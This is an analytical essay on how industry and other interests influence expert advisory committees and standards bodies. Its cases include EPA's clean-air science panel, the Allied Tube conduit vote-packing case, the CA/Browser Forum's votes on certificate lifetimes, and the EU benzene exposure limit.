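The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported that two other members of the re-formed committee, including the Georgia state regulator James Boylan, had been on the official committee in 2019. Both joined the unanimous finding that 12 µg/m³ was inadequate, so this view was not confined to the dismissed panel and its allies. The World Health Organization had separately cut its recommended annual limit from 10 to 5 µg/m³ in 2021. The dismissed panel's advice was therefore unlikely to be an outlier, although the WHO relied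 on much of the same epidemiology.

Because the official committee split, EPA could keep the old limit and point to advisers who supported it. The unanimous advice in 2022 made keeping the limit at 12 much harder to defend. An interest that prefers the existing rule may therefore need only a few members who can prevent a consensus, rather than a majority.

The evidence supports the conclusion that political appointees changed the membership in a way that favoured the outcome many regulated companies wanted, but it does not establish capture. In 2019 GAO found that EPA had skipped a key step when it appointed 20 members to this committee and the Science Advisory Board in 2018. The files did not contain the staff's reasons for proposing candidates. That is a serious flaw in the process, but it does not show that an industry chose the members.

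### The case for changing the members

Defenders of the changes argue that money from an agency can bias its advisers, just as money from a company can. A scientist whose laboratory depends heavily on an EPA grant may hesitate to criticise the agency's draft. Researchers who helped build a field may also be too confident in its methods. Louis Anthony Cox, who chaired the official committee in 2019, argued that EPA's draft moved too readily from statistical associations to causal claims. That is a legitimate scientific argument, and a panel of air-pollution epidemiologists might not have considered it fully.

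These are good reasons to add a sceptical statistician, or to have members step aside when the committee discusses their own studies, but weaker reasons to exclude all grant holders while admitting company employees. A grant holder's pay does not obviously depend on whether the limit is 9 or 12, whereas a company may have to spend money on pollution controls if the limit falls. The studies of FDA committees also suggest that ties to one sponsor matter more than a general connection to the field, although they did not cover government grants.

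Supporters also say that state regulators know things that professors don't, because they run the monitors and enforce the limits. But the dismissed panel already included people who had worked for state air agencies in New York and Vermont, as well as Ronald Wyzga, who had worked at a research institute funded by power companies. State agencies can have positions of their own. The Texas regulator, TCEQ, told EPA during the same review that it should keep the limit at 12, and one of TCEQ's scientists, Sabine Lange, was on the official committee.

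The last argument is that both parties replace advisers. Michael Regan, Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed the whole committee in 2021, and Trump's appointees did the same in January 2025. *EPA fires science advisers* (Reilly, 2025) described the second dismissal as an echo of the first. EPA said it was reversing the politicisation of the committee under Biden. This is a fair criticism of Regan's method, even if the members he chose were better qualified, because dismissing every member gives the next administration a precedent for doing the same.

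### The committee and the limit in 2026

The committee's seats stayed empty for more than a year, until EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, filled them on 9 March 2026. He named Cox as chair. The other members were state regulators from Indiana and Texas, a second private consultant, someone from a Colorado eye practice, and employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black, a sooty powder used in tyres. In EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026), Zeldin said that the two regulators would give states "a stronger voice at EPA".

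The new roster has some balance by interest, since it includes states, companies and consultants, but less by viewpoint and sector. Zeldin appointed no academic researchers, although they usually make up most of the committee and many had been nominated (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). He also appointed no one from an environmental or patient group. Zeldin described all seven members as experts who would give independent advice, but two work for companies whose plants may have to meet stricter controls if the committee recommends lower limits. It is common for members appointed as independent experts to work for stakeholders.

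The new committee held its first public meeting in July 2026. At about the same time, two non-profit groups brought former advisers together in an Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group to do the same work outside the government (Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*). The country may soon have two sets of advice on each pollutant. Comparing them could be useful, but each political side's preference is predictable.

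The limit of 9 has survived so far. Trump's EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike it down, and on 26 June 2026 three judges unanimously refused (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*). In July a California judge ordered the agency to name the areas that breach the limit by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*). Business groups took the case to the Supreme Court in August, arguing that EPA skipped a thorough scientific review and should have considered costs (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). Twenty-five states also asked for a review, and the Supreme Court appears not to have decided by mid-November whether to hear the case.

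Replacing the committee has not yet changed the limit for fine particles. The agency tried to remove the limit through the courts, where the 2022 advice was already part of the record. The new members would have more influence if EPA proposed a new limit through the ordinary process, because it would then need new advice. They are also likely to advise on the current reviews of lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides.

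### Packing the vote: plastic pipes and steel companies

An organised interest that can't choose the members can sometimes bring in members of its own. The classic example is *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. The facts below come from the opinion, as published by FindLaw.

The National Fire Protection Association is a private body that writes the most influential electrical code in the United States. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law with little or no change. The association had more than 31,500 members from industry, labour, universities, insurers, medicine, fire services and government, so its membership was broadly balanced by interest.

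The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubes, called conduit. In 1980 Indian Head began to sell plastic conduit and proposed that the next edition allow it too. The company said plastic was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that the plastic might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

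After one of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, it needed a simple majority of the members attending the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. They recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their membership fees and expenses. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and staff from divisions that did not sell electrical products.

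Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and when to vote, using walkie-talkies and hand signals. Few of the recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none of them spoke against the proposal. The meeting rejected it by 394 votes to 390.

If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, they cast 58% of the votes against plastic, and the proposal would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. The campaign cost a little over $435 per recruit, which was cheap for an outcome that could keep a competitor out of much of the national market.

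Indian Head appealed to the association's board. The board accepted that the steel group had circumvented the rules, but found that it had not broken them and let the vote stand. Indian Head sued under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade. A jury awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the law triples. Allied argued that it was protected because it was trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and lobbying a government is generally immune from antitrust claims.

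The Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two. It held that companies with an economic interest in a private standard cannot claim the immunity when they help decide the standard. It also held that following the association's rules to the letter was not enough to justify their conduct. The Court did not set out exactly what antitrust law requires of members of standards bodies.

The jury also found that Allied had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. The 1984 code then allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of fewer than three storeys, which suggests that others took the fire risk seriously. So the steel companies may have been partly right about the danger. But they prevented the meeting from judging it properly by sending 230 people who did not speak, when they could have sent a toxicologist to explain the problem with the fumes.

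A limit on each interest's share of seats can't prevent vote packing if the final vote is open to anyone who pays a membership fee. A waiting period before new members can vote would make packing harder, and so would leaving the technical decision with the panel. Antitrust law helps only in some cases. Indian Head had lost profits and could afford to sue, but a tenants' group worried about toxic fumes probably could not have brought the same case. Companies that pack a government committee's hearing would also have a stronger claim to antitrust immunity, because they would be petitioning the government directly.

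### Staff, money and time

Stakeholders with the same number of seats can differ in their capacity to use them. On the solvent committee, the makers' two members might have a toxicology department, a lawyer and a consultant who can prepare a first draft, while the union's two members might have little time even to read the papers. Most of the discussion will then concern the makers' draft, even though every member has the same vote.

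Most measurements of this imbalance come from rule-making, not from advisory committees. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined the records of about 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Before the agency published a proposal, industry groups averaged more than 80 recorded contacts with it per rule, while public interest groups averaged fewer than one. Industry then supplied about 80% of the formal comments and public interest groups about 4%. On roughly half the rules, no public interest group commented.

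These figures are strong evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of undue influence, because a rule on factory emissions affects hundreds of factories, and many of their comments may have been correct. Most of the important changes that EPA made after the comments weakened its proposals, but the study can't show whether those changes fixed real mistakes or resulted from pressure. Still, an official who hears from one side 80 times and from the other less than once, on average, is unlikely to notice when the first side has left something out.

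The dismissed air panel also needed money to meet. Its members had lost their official role, so the Union of Concerned Scientists booked a room, published the papers and handled public comments. It now offers a toolkit for other scientists who want to convene their own panels. Such support may help to correct a captured committee, but it also makes the alternative committee dependent on an advocacy group.

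A ministry can reduce the gap by paying smaller groups for their time and giving them access to a technical adviser. It can also have its own neutral staff write the first draft. These measures address the imbalance more directly than adding a seat would.

### Who supplies the facts

Even a committee with fairly appointed, well-supported members can depend on an interested party for its evidence. This is most likely when only one company makes a chemical, since that company may hold the only toxicity studies and measurements of workers' exposure.

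The best evidence comes from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private body whose recommended limits for workplace chemicals, known as threshold limit values, have been copied into law in many countries. In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) reviewed the documents behind the limits and found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting limits for 104 substances, and were the only basis for 15 of these. They asked for copies of the unpublished material but mostly failed to get them.

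They also found that the committee listed some company employees as consultants and gave them the main responsibility for developing limits on their employers' products. So a company could shape the advice without having a vote, and a count of the voting members would not have shown this.

Nobody outside the company could check its unpublished studies, so the committee had to trust the party with the most to lose from a strict limit. Its members also could not know whether the company had withheld other studies. The finding doesn't show that the limits were too high, because an unpublished study can be accurate and a company's scientists may know its chemicals better than anyone else.

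In the EPA case, the agency itself restricted the flow of information. The committee could debate with the original panel, but the agency replaced that panel with consultants who answered questions in writing. The seven members therefore got answers only to the questions they thought to ask, which the hidden-profile experiments suggest is a poor way to discover what one doesn't know.

### Does a committee need industry members?

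The main objection to excluding industry is that companies have information nobody else has. If a solvent's manufacturers hold the only exposure data on it, a committee without that data will make a worse estimate. For some of the substances that Castleman and Ziem studied, the alternative to relying on company data may have been no exposure limit at all.

But a company or other interested party can share what it knows without a seat or a vote. Some states, for example, may argue that a common type of air monitor reads too high, which could push counties over the limit of 9, as Jones reports. These states have a stake in the answer, but their technical knowledge is useful. They can send EPA the monitoring data and ask it to exclude biased readings, and other specialists can check whether they are right.

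The FDA's drug committees already hear from industry without giving it a vote. This works partly because a company can't sell a new drug until it has submitted its studies, so it has a strong reason to hand over the data.

A committee has less leverage over the makers of a solvent that is already on sale. If the solvent can be sold without a limit while the evidence is incomplete, its makers may gain from withholding their measurements, even if they have a seat on the committee. The seat would let them hear the other members' arguments and vote on the result while still choosing what to disclose. The ministry would do better to require the data by law, or to set a strict provisional limit and relax it only if the makers publish studies showing that a higher limit is safe.

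## How voting and consensus rules weaken advice

A strict provisional limit would help because it would apply by default, so the solvent's makers would lose something whenever the committee failed to agree. Rules like this can matter more than who sits on the committee. Two committees with the same members and evidence can recommend very different limits if they differ in how many members must agree, who drafts the proposal or what happens when talks fail.

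### Three groups and one limit

Suppose employers, officials and workers are negotiating the limit for another workplace chemical, as they do in the EU. The legal limit is now 1.0 ppm. Employers prefer 0.6, officials 0.3 and workers 0.05. All three must agree, or the limit stays at 1.0. Each group accepts any limit at least as close to its preference as 1.0 is.

The employers prefer a limit of 0.6, which is 0.4 below the present limit of 1.0, so they accept anything from 0.2 to 1.0. Officials and workers dislike the present limit so much that they would accept any cut. Only values from 0.2 to 1.0 can pass, so the employers alone determine how strict the limit can get.

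Where the result falls within that range depends on who makes the proposal. If workers make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, they ask for 0.2, the strictest value that employers will accept. Officials would propose 0.3 and employers 0.6, and both proposals would pass. The loosest result is three times the strictest, although nobody's views or information have changed.

Now suppose the ministry announces that a limit of 0.05 will apply unless the three groups agree on another. Workers already have the limit they want, so they refuse any other and 0.05 stands. No default between 0.05 and 0.6 can change under this rule, because workers would reject any increase and employers would reject any decrease.

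The table compares this rule with one that needs only two of the three groups.

| Groups that must agree | Default (ppm) | Employers propose | Officials propose | Workers propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Any two | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Any two | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

A veto can also keep evidence out of the advice. Suppose a new study convinces officials that the limit should be 0.1. If any two groups can decide, officials propose 0.1 and workers support them. If all three must agree and the default is 1.0, officials cannot get a limit below 0.2 unless the study also convinces the employers. Extra seats for workers or toxicologists would not help, because each group votes as a bloc.

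This is a lowest-common-denominator outcome, but milder than critics often describe. The least willing group limits what can pass, but it gets its preferred value only if it also writes the proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of bargaining in 1978, for a committee that puts a single proposal to voters.

The example assumes that everyone knows what the others would accept. In practice, employers may insist that they can't go below 0.5 when they could. Negotiations also often cover several issues at once, so employers might accept 0.1 in return for five years to comply. A veto can be useful if the group that holds it knows something the others don't, such as that no instrument on the market can measure 0.1 reliably.

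### How long should a web certificate last?

The CA/Browser Forum, which writes the rules for web certificates, has voted repeatedly on one safety question and published each member's vote. Readers can therefore see what happened when the default changed.

A secure website sends each visitor's browser a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate issuer, also called a certificate authority or CA, checks that the applicant controls the name before signing the file. Each browser maker keeps a list of issuers it trusts, and its browser warns visitors about certificates from anyone else.

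An attacker who steals a site's key can impersonate the site to anyone whose traffic they can intercept. The issuer can revoke the certificate, but browsers that can't check whether it has done so generally load the page anyway. Browsers reliably check the expiry date, so a shorter certificate lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful. It also limits the harm when a domain changes hands and the previous owner still holds a valid certificate.

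Google's Chrome Root Program, in *Moving Forward, Together*, cites Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in software that most secure websites used. More than 500,000 certificates needed replacing, but a month later only 14% of the affected sites had taken all the necessary steps.

The forum's voting members are issuers, who sell or give away certificates, and browser makers. A proposal needs two thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions, so either group can block it. Website owners, who have to install the certificates, and visitors, who bear the risk, have no vote. If a ballot fails, the existing maximum stays in the rulebook.

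| Vote | Proposed maximum lifetime | Issuers for, against, abstaining | Browser makers for, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days, down from 39 months | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | 24, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
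| April 2025 | 47 days by March 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

### From 39 months to 398 days

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* would have limited certificates to 398 days. In the February 2017 vote, the only issuer to support it was Let's Encrypt, which already issued 90-day certificates. The ballot also failed among the browser makers, so the issuers' veto was not the only obstacle. Google and Mozilla voted for it, Microsoft and Qihoo 360 voted against, and Apple abstained.

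Some of the opposition was technical. Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that cutting certificate lifetimes from two years to one year, or even 90 days, would make no significant difference to security, and that only a window of three days or less would. In *Certificate lifetimes*, Markham (2017) replied for Mozilla that narrowing this window was not the reason for the proposal. Browser makers have since relied heavily on that reason, so Hallam-Baker's objection deserved a fuller answer.

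Weeks later the members settled on a maximum of 825 days, roughly midway between the old maximum and the failed proposal. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) presented this figure as the consensus that emerged from the February vote. According to Hall's *Results on Ballot 193* (2017), no issuer voted against it. Mozilla abstained. Markham's *Voting has started on Ballot 193* (2017) called the compromise an improvement but considered it unwise to pass it without deciding whether 825 days was the final goal or a first step.

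In 2019, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* again proposed limiting certificates to 398 days, partly because mistakes took so long to disappear. An issuer could reuse a check of a site's details for up to 825 days and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825, so an error could survive for four and a half years. The browser makers now agreed with one another, and all seven that voted were in favour, but only 35% of the issuers were.

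The issuers objected mainly that website owners weren't ready. Many owners renewed certificates by hand, and some used old devices or software that couldn't renew them automatically. Several issuers had surveyed their customers, who said much the same. The web-security blogger Scott Helme thought the survey questions were loaded or vague. He suspected that some issuers weren't ready themselves, because he knew of only about five that supported automatic renewal. He predicted that the browser makers would make their next attempt outside the forum.

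At a forum meeting in February 2020, Apple announced that its products would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September that year if their lifetime was more than 398 days. Entrust, which had voted no in 2017 and 2019, warned customers in *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) that Apple might also stop trusting the issuer's root certificate, on which all its other certificates depend. Some issuers were unhappy with Apple's approach. Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked Apple to state publicly that a longer certificate would violate its policy, and another issuer's representative wanted the details in Apple's published rules.

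Apple didn't need any votes for this. The forum's maximum was still 825 days, but few website owners would buy a certificate that didn't work on an iPhone. In practice the default was now 398 days, so an issuer gained little by continuing to vote no.

In July 2020 the forum put the 398-day limit into its own rules. Seven of the issuers that had voted against it in 2019 voted in favour. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) combined the limit with many other requirements that browser makers had already imposed, so a yes vote didn't necessarily mean support for 398 days. Zacharopoulos (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, voted yes for the Greek issuer HARICA but called the ballot "overloaded". Cisco, which votes as a browser maker, supported 398 days but abstained because it worried about the precedent of adopting rules that the forum had rejected (Purvis, 2020, in *VOTING BEGINS*).

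### The debate over 47 days

Wilson (2025), in *Discussion Period Begins*, proposed on Apple's behalf to cut the maximum in stages to 47 days. Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed the proposal. The discussion lasted more than two months, and several issuers raised serious objections:

- **Volume.** Going from 398 days to 47 means issuing about eight times as many certificates. Issuers must also record them in public logs, which volunteers and companies use to spot fraudulent certificates. HARICA's engineers doubted that the logs and the tools that search them could cope.
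- **Old systems.** Buypass, a Norwegian issuer, said that some customers, including in the health sector, probably couldn't automate in time. A Cisco representative set out a five-year plan for large organisations, which would have put the last step in March 2030.
- **Small benefit.** About 445,000 .com and .net domains a year change owners. HARICA set this against some 175 million registered domains, or about 0.25%, and thought it unreasonable to burden all the other owners. It suggested checking registration records for changes of ownership instead.
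- **Weak evidence of harm.** SwissSign questioned figures on stolen keys that came from revocation records, because issuers had used the label "key compromise" loosely. One participant with 20 years' experience said that attackers rarely obtained the keys in such cases.

Zane Ma, whose research supplied many of the figures, answered some of these points. Ma's team found key compromises at about 202,000 domains in roughly 18 months, and 65% of the events came from a single incident at GoDaddy in which an attacker did obtain keys. They estimated that a 90-day maximum would have cut these domains' total exposure time by 75%, and a 45-day maximum by 90%. The team could not detect every transfer, so the 445,000 changes of ownership were a minimum.

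These figures strongly support cutting certificate lifetimes well below 398 days, but they give weaker support for going below 90. Most of the reduction in exposure comes from the first cut, and exposure leads to harm only if an attacker also intercepts someone's traffic. But renewing every six weeks adds little work for a site that already renews automatically. Netflix supported 47 days because it sometimes lets outside companies obtain certificates for part of its domain and wants those certificates to expire soon after the relationship ends.

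HARICA also proposed surveying website owners about their costs. Google's representatives saw no value in this, because many owners confuse public websites with internal systems and those who had already automated would have little reason to reply. These are real problems, but as a result the forum voted without a good estimate of what the change would cost the people who had to make it.

The objections changed the timetable. Wilson moved the 47-day limit from March 2028 to March 2029, and later did the same for a rule that issuers must recheck control of a domain every 10 days. Nobody voted against the final version, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027. The issuer SSL.com has sold 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026, according to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS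 Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

### Did the browser makers' power decide the vote?

The 2020 vote largely followed Apple's decision. Apple had already announced its limit on certificate lifetimes, and seven issuers changed their votes within a year. Customers' old equipment can't have improved enough in ten months to explain the change. The ballot bundled the limit with other measures, so the size of Apple's influence is uncertain, but the issuers couldn't have made Apple's devices accept 825-day certificates again.

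The 2025 vote is harder to explain, because HARICA, Buypass and SwissSign had all argued for stopping at 90 or 100 days and then voted for 47. Chrome Root Program had proposed a 90-day maximum and said it might make some changes only in its own policy. *90 day SSL certificates are on the way*, from Sectigo, quotes an earlier version of the proposal that mentioned "a future policy update or CA/Browser Forum Ballot Proposal". During the 2025 debate, Google's representative again referred to acting through its own policy, and HARICA's representative wrote that "CAs will follow whatever adoption rate the Browsers decide on".

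But the issuers had other reasons to support the change. Automatic renewal had become much more common, and Google said that most certificates already lasted 90 days or less. Some issuers also stood to profit. Sectigo sells software that manages certificates automatically, according to its press release *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* (2025), and customers who must renew eight times a year have more reason to buy it.

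The electorate had also changed. Of the 25 issuers that voted yes in 2025, six had voted no in 2019 under the same name, seven had voted yes, and 12 had abstained or not voted. Three other 2019 opponents, Entrust, SECOM and TWCA, abstained in 2025. If these nine opponents had all voted no again, the proposal would have had 19 of 28 votes, exactly the minimum needed to pass. One of those 19 came from VikingCloud, the successor to SecureTrust, which had also voted no in 2019. New voters therefore account for much of the shift, but the ballot would not have passed comfortably if the former opponents had not changed position.

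The browser makers' power to act alone therefore seems to be the main cause of the 398-day limit and one of several causes of the 47-day limit. It also made the forum's two-thirds rule much less important than its wording suggests, because the issuers could block a ballot but couldn't stop browser makers from adopting the same policy themselves.

That power has helped website visitors in this case, but nothing ensures that browser makers will always use it well. They could impose a rule with large costs and little benefit, and issuers would still have to comply. HARICA asked why the forum should commit to 47 days now when it could vote on that step once the 100-day limit was working. Before April 2025, a deadlock would have left the maximum certificate lifetime at 398 days, but now a deadlock means that it falls to 47 days in 2029, and the browser makers can veto any ballot to delay that.

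### When agencies negotiate their rules

US agencies have tried consensus more formally through negotiated rulemaking, in which representatives of the affected interests join agency officials on a committee to draft a regulation before the agency publishes a proposal. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, consensus means that every interest represented agrees, unless the committee chooses another definition. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency normally proposes the agreed text and takes public comments on it. Otherwise, the agency writes the rule itself.

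This default is very different from leaving an old limit in place. Suppose everyone in the chemical example expects officials to impose their preferred 0.3 if talks fail. Employers will not accept anything stricter, and workers will not accept anything looser, so the limit will be 0.3 with or without talks. The talks can still help if the groups have information to share or other things to trade, such as a later deadline or a cheaper way of measuring exposure. The quality of the result then depends heavily on whether the agency would write a good rule on its own and whether the parties believe it would.

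Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to be faster and to lead to fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Coglianese compared EPA's negotiated rules with its ordinary ones and found that negotiation saved no meaningful time. Opponents challenged six of the 12 completed negotiated rules (50%) in court. Coglianese's earlier research found a rate of about 26% for EPA rules under two major statutes, and 35% for significant ones.

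Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. EPA may also have chosen unusually contentious subjects for negotiation. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop the method, objected that a simple count gives a minor, quickly dropped petition the same weight as a major case. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that consensus prevents litigation. An agreement binds only those who take part, and even they may later disagree about what they agreed to.

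Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein replied in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000) that Coglianese had judged the method too narrowly. In interviews about eight negotiated EPA rules and six conventional ones, participants in the negotiations gave higher ratings on most measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis and how much they had learned. Freeman and Langbein concluded that the method's main benefit is legitimacy, because participants are more willing to accept the rule.

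Their study is better evidence about acceptance than about accuracy. People who have spent months reaching an agreement have a reason to think well of it, and the interviewers asked them to rate the science but had no one else check it. Still, the ratings count against the idea that participants feel they are bargaining the science away.

In *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, Coglianese also argued that committee members who need everyone's agreement may choose tractable issues over important ones and settle on vague wording that each side can read in its own way. A count of lawsuits or a satisfaction survey would not detect the first problem, since nobody sues over a subject the committee left out. Neither Coglianese nor Freeman and Langbein measured whether negotiated rules protected people better than rules the agency would have written alone.

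Some internet bodies don't require everyone to agree and instead use rough consensus, in which a chair can move on despite a few objections.

### Two negotiations at one agency

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, has run several open processes in which companies and civil society groups try to agree on voluntary standards, and two of them had very different outcomes.

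In February 2014 NTIA brought stakeholders together to write a code of conduct for companies that use facial recognition. In June 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups left, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They had asked for a minimum rule that companies get people's permission before using the technology to identify them by name as they walked down the street. The groups said industry participants would not agree even to that.

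This deadlock arose in large part because most companies could carry on as before if the talks failed. No federal law specifically restricted companies' use of facial recognition, although Illinois and Texas required consent for some uses. Companies therefore had little reason to accept a consent rule. The privacy groups could offer only their endorsement in return, and they withdrew it. In 2016, the remaining participants finished recommendations that encouraged companies to be open about their use of the technology but did not require consent.

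The document went ahead without the groups, but their departure showed readers that they did not support it. If they had stayed and accepted a weaker text, the final version might have looked like a consensus between industry and privacy advocates. When a body publishes only an agreed text, readers cannot see this kind of disagreement unless someone walks out.

In July 2018 NTIA began a similar process on software bills of materials, which list the components inside a piece of software. Most programs contain code that other people wrote. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital with bills of materials can look up which of its systems contain that component. Without them, it may have to ask each supplier and wait.

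The participants divided the work among several groups, published a shared description of what a bill should contain, and had hospitals and medical device makers try it out. In May 2021, after a series of serious cyberattacks, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to publish minimum requirements. NTIA did so two months later. Its baseline has seven data fields, including the supplier's name, the component's name and its version. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the FDA a bill of materials when they apply to sell a new device.

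The same agency ran both processes and opened them to anyone, so openness alone can't explain the difference. The software talks had an easier subject. Many software companies also buy software, so a company that had to list its own components would gain from seeing its suppliers' lists. The participants mostly had to decide on a format, whereas the facial recognition talks were about whether companies needed permission to do something profitable. The government also had more to offer software suppliers, because those that wanted federal contracts had reason to expect that officials would eventually ask for the lists.

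Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. The software baseline was also modest. It only required suppliers to list the components they had included directly, with enough detail for a buyer to trace the rest, and it let them mark what they did not know. But it gave buyers and regulators a common format that they could later make stricter.

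## Expert limits and negotiated limits for workplace chemicals in the EU

The EU also negotiates limits on workers' exposure to chemicals that cause cancer, but it regularly does so in two stages, with a panel of scientists publishing its own figure before the talks begin. Both figures are public, so anyone can check how far the negotiated limit is from the level the scientists considered safe.

### Four steps to a limit

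1. The Committee for Risk Assessment, a panel of independent experts at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), works out a health-based value for the substance. It ignores cost.
2. The Advisory Committee on Safety and Health at Work considers that value along with data on cost and feasibility, and gives its own opinion. Each member state sends three full members, one each for the government, trade unions and employers.
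3. The European Commission proposes a limit, with an assessment of its effects on workers and businesses.
4. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend the proposal and adopt it. Member states may then set stricter limits but not looser ones.

The stakeholder committee is made up of representatives who work in three groups. They vote separately from the scientists and have no vote on the scientists' limit value, though they can submit comments and data.

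### How the scientists reached 0.05 ppm for benzene

Benzene is a component of crude oil and petrol that damages bone marrow and causes leukaemia. Since the 1990s the EU limit had been 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day. In March 2017 the Commission asked for a new assessment. ECHA published a draft in October and gave interested parties four weeks to comment. On 9 March 2018 the scientists agreed by consensus on 0.05 ppm, one twentieth of the legal limit.

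Many toxicologists had regarded benzene as a carcinogen with no safe level. ECHA's committee concluded in its *Opinion on scientific evaluation of occupational exposure limits for Benzene* (2018) that a safe level exists, because benzene appears to damage chromosomes mostly by indirect routes, and cells can defend themselves against small amounts of that damage.

The committee then looked for the threshold in studies of workers' blood cells:

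- At about 1 ppm, several studies found chromosome damage.
- At about 0.5 ppm, some studies of refinery workers found it too.
- Between 0.1 and 1 ppm, other studies found borderline effects or none, but many had too few subjects to detect a small effect.
- Below 0.1 ppm, the more reliable studies found no relevant effects.

The scientists estimated downwards from the finding at 1 ppm, which they considered more reliable, instead of taking 0.1 ppm as the level without harm. They also thought it prudent to assume that bone marrow is more sensitive than the blood cells in the studies, since leukaemia begins in the marrow.

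The value of 0.05 ppm therefore comes from a risk assessment with some caution built in. Even that level carries some risk if the committee was wrong about the threshold, though a somewhat higher level would also be safe if it was too cautious about the marrow.

### The industry's figures

A year later APA, Concawe and FuelsEurope, three industry bodies for oil refining and petrochemicals, offered a benzene limit of 0.5 ppm within three years and 0.25 ppm in five to seven years (*Industry view for the revision of the benzene OEL*, 2019). The industry said it already met 0.5 ppm, so the first step would have cost it little.

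The industry presented 0.25 ppm as a scientific result, not an economic compromise. Its experts had ranked nearly 100 studies by quality and concluded that effects appeared only at 2 ppm and above. They took 0.5 ppm as the level without harm and halved it in case bone marrow was more sensitive. Both sides allowed for the marrow, but they disagreed mainly about which studies to trust and how far below the observed effects to set a safe level.

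The industry also cited cost, estimating that refineries and steam crackers (the plants that make the basic ingredients of plastics) would have to invest up to €600 million to reach 0.25 ppm and up to €5 billion to reach 0.05 ppm. Annual running costs would rise by up to €200 million at 0.25 ppm and by more than €1 billion at 0.05 ppm. These figures come from an interested party, but a large difference is plausible because the stricter limit would mean replacing valves and seals throughout a plant.

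In April 2019 industry representatives asked Commission officials how they could influence the decision on the benzene limit. According to FuelsEurope's *Conference call on Benzene OEL* (2019), which contains the industry's minutes, an official replied that nobody would discuss or change the scientists' evaluation unless there was a new opinion. Cost would be considered only when the three groups negotiated the limit. The negotiators could agree on a limit above 0.05 ppm but could not claim that the scientists had recommended it.

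The industry representatives complained that benzene had been a pilot case for the committee, that the consultation had been too short and that the scientists would not review the industry's new analysis. The complaint about timing is fair, since four weeks is a short time to respond to a review of decades of research. But the scientists should review the new analysis and correct any flaws in the assessment, because negotiators who chose between the two sets of toxicology themselves would be bargaining over facts.

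The industry also asked what would happen if the groups failed to agree. The official said the groups normally have to agree, and that the EU could instead deal with benzene under REACH, its general chemicals law. Unlike the employers in the earlier bargaining example, the industry could not be sure that the old limit of 1 ppm would remain if talks deadlocked.

### What the three groups agreed

In June 2019 governments, employers and unions agreed on a limit of 0.5 ppm, to apply two years after the new law entered into force, and 0.2 ppm after four years. They also advised the Commission to start studying a further cut by January 2028 and to propose one by 2030 "where appropriate".

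In the Advisory Committee on Safety and Health at Work's *Opinion on an EU Binding Occupational Exposure Limit Value (BOEL) for Benzene* (2019), each group could add its own comments to the joint text. The government group added none. Employers asked for three more years for foundries, where high casting temperatures make it hard to replace the binders that give off benzene. Unions wanted a limit of 0.05 ppm by January 2030 and said they had "conceded" the long wait to get a unanimous opinion.

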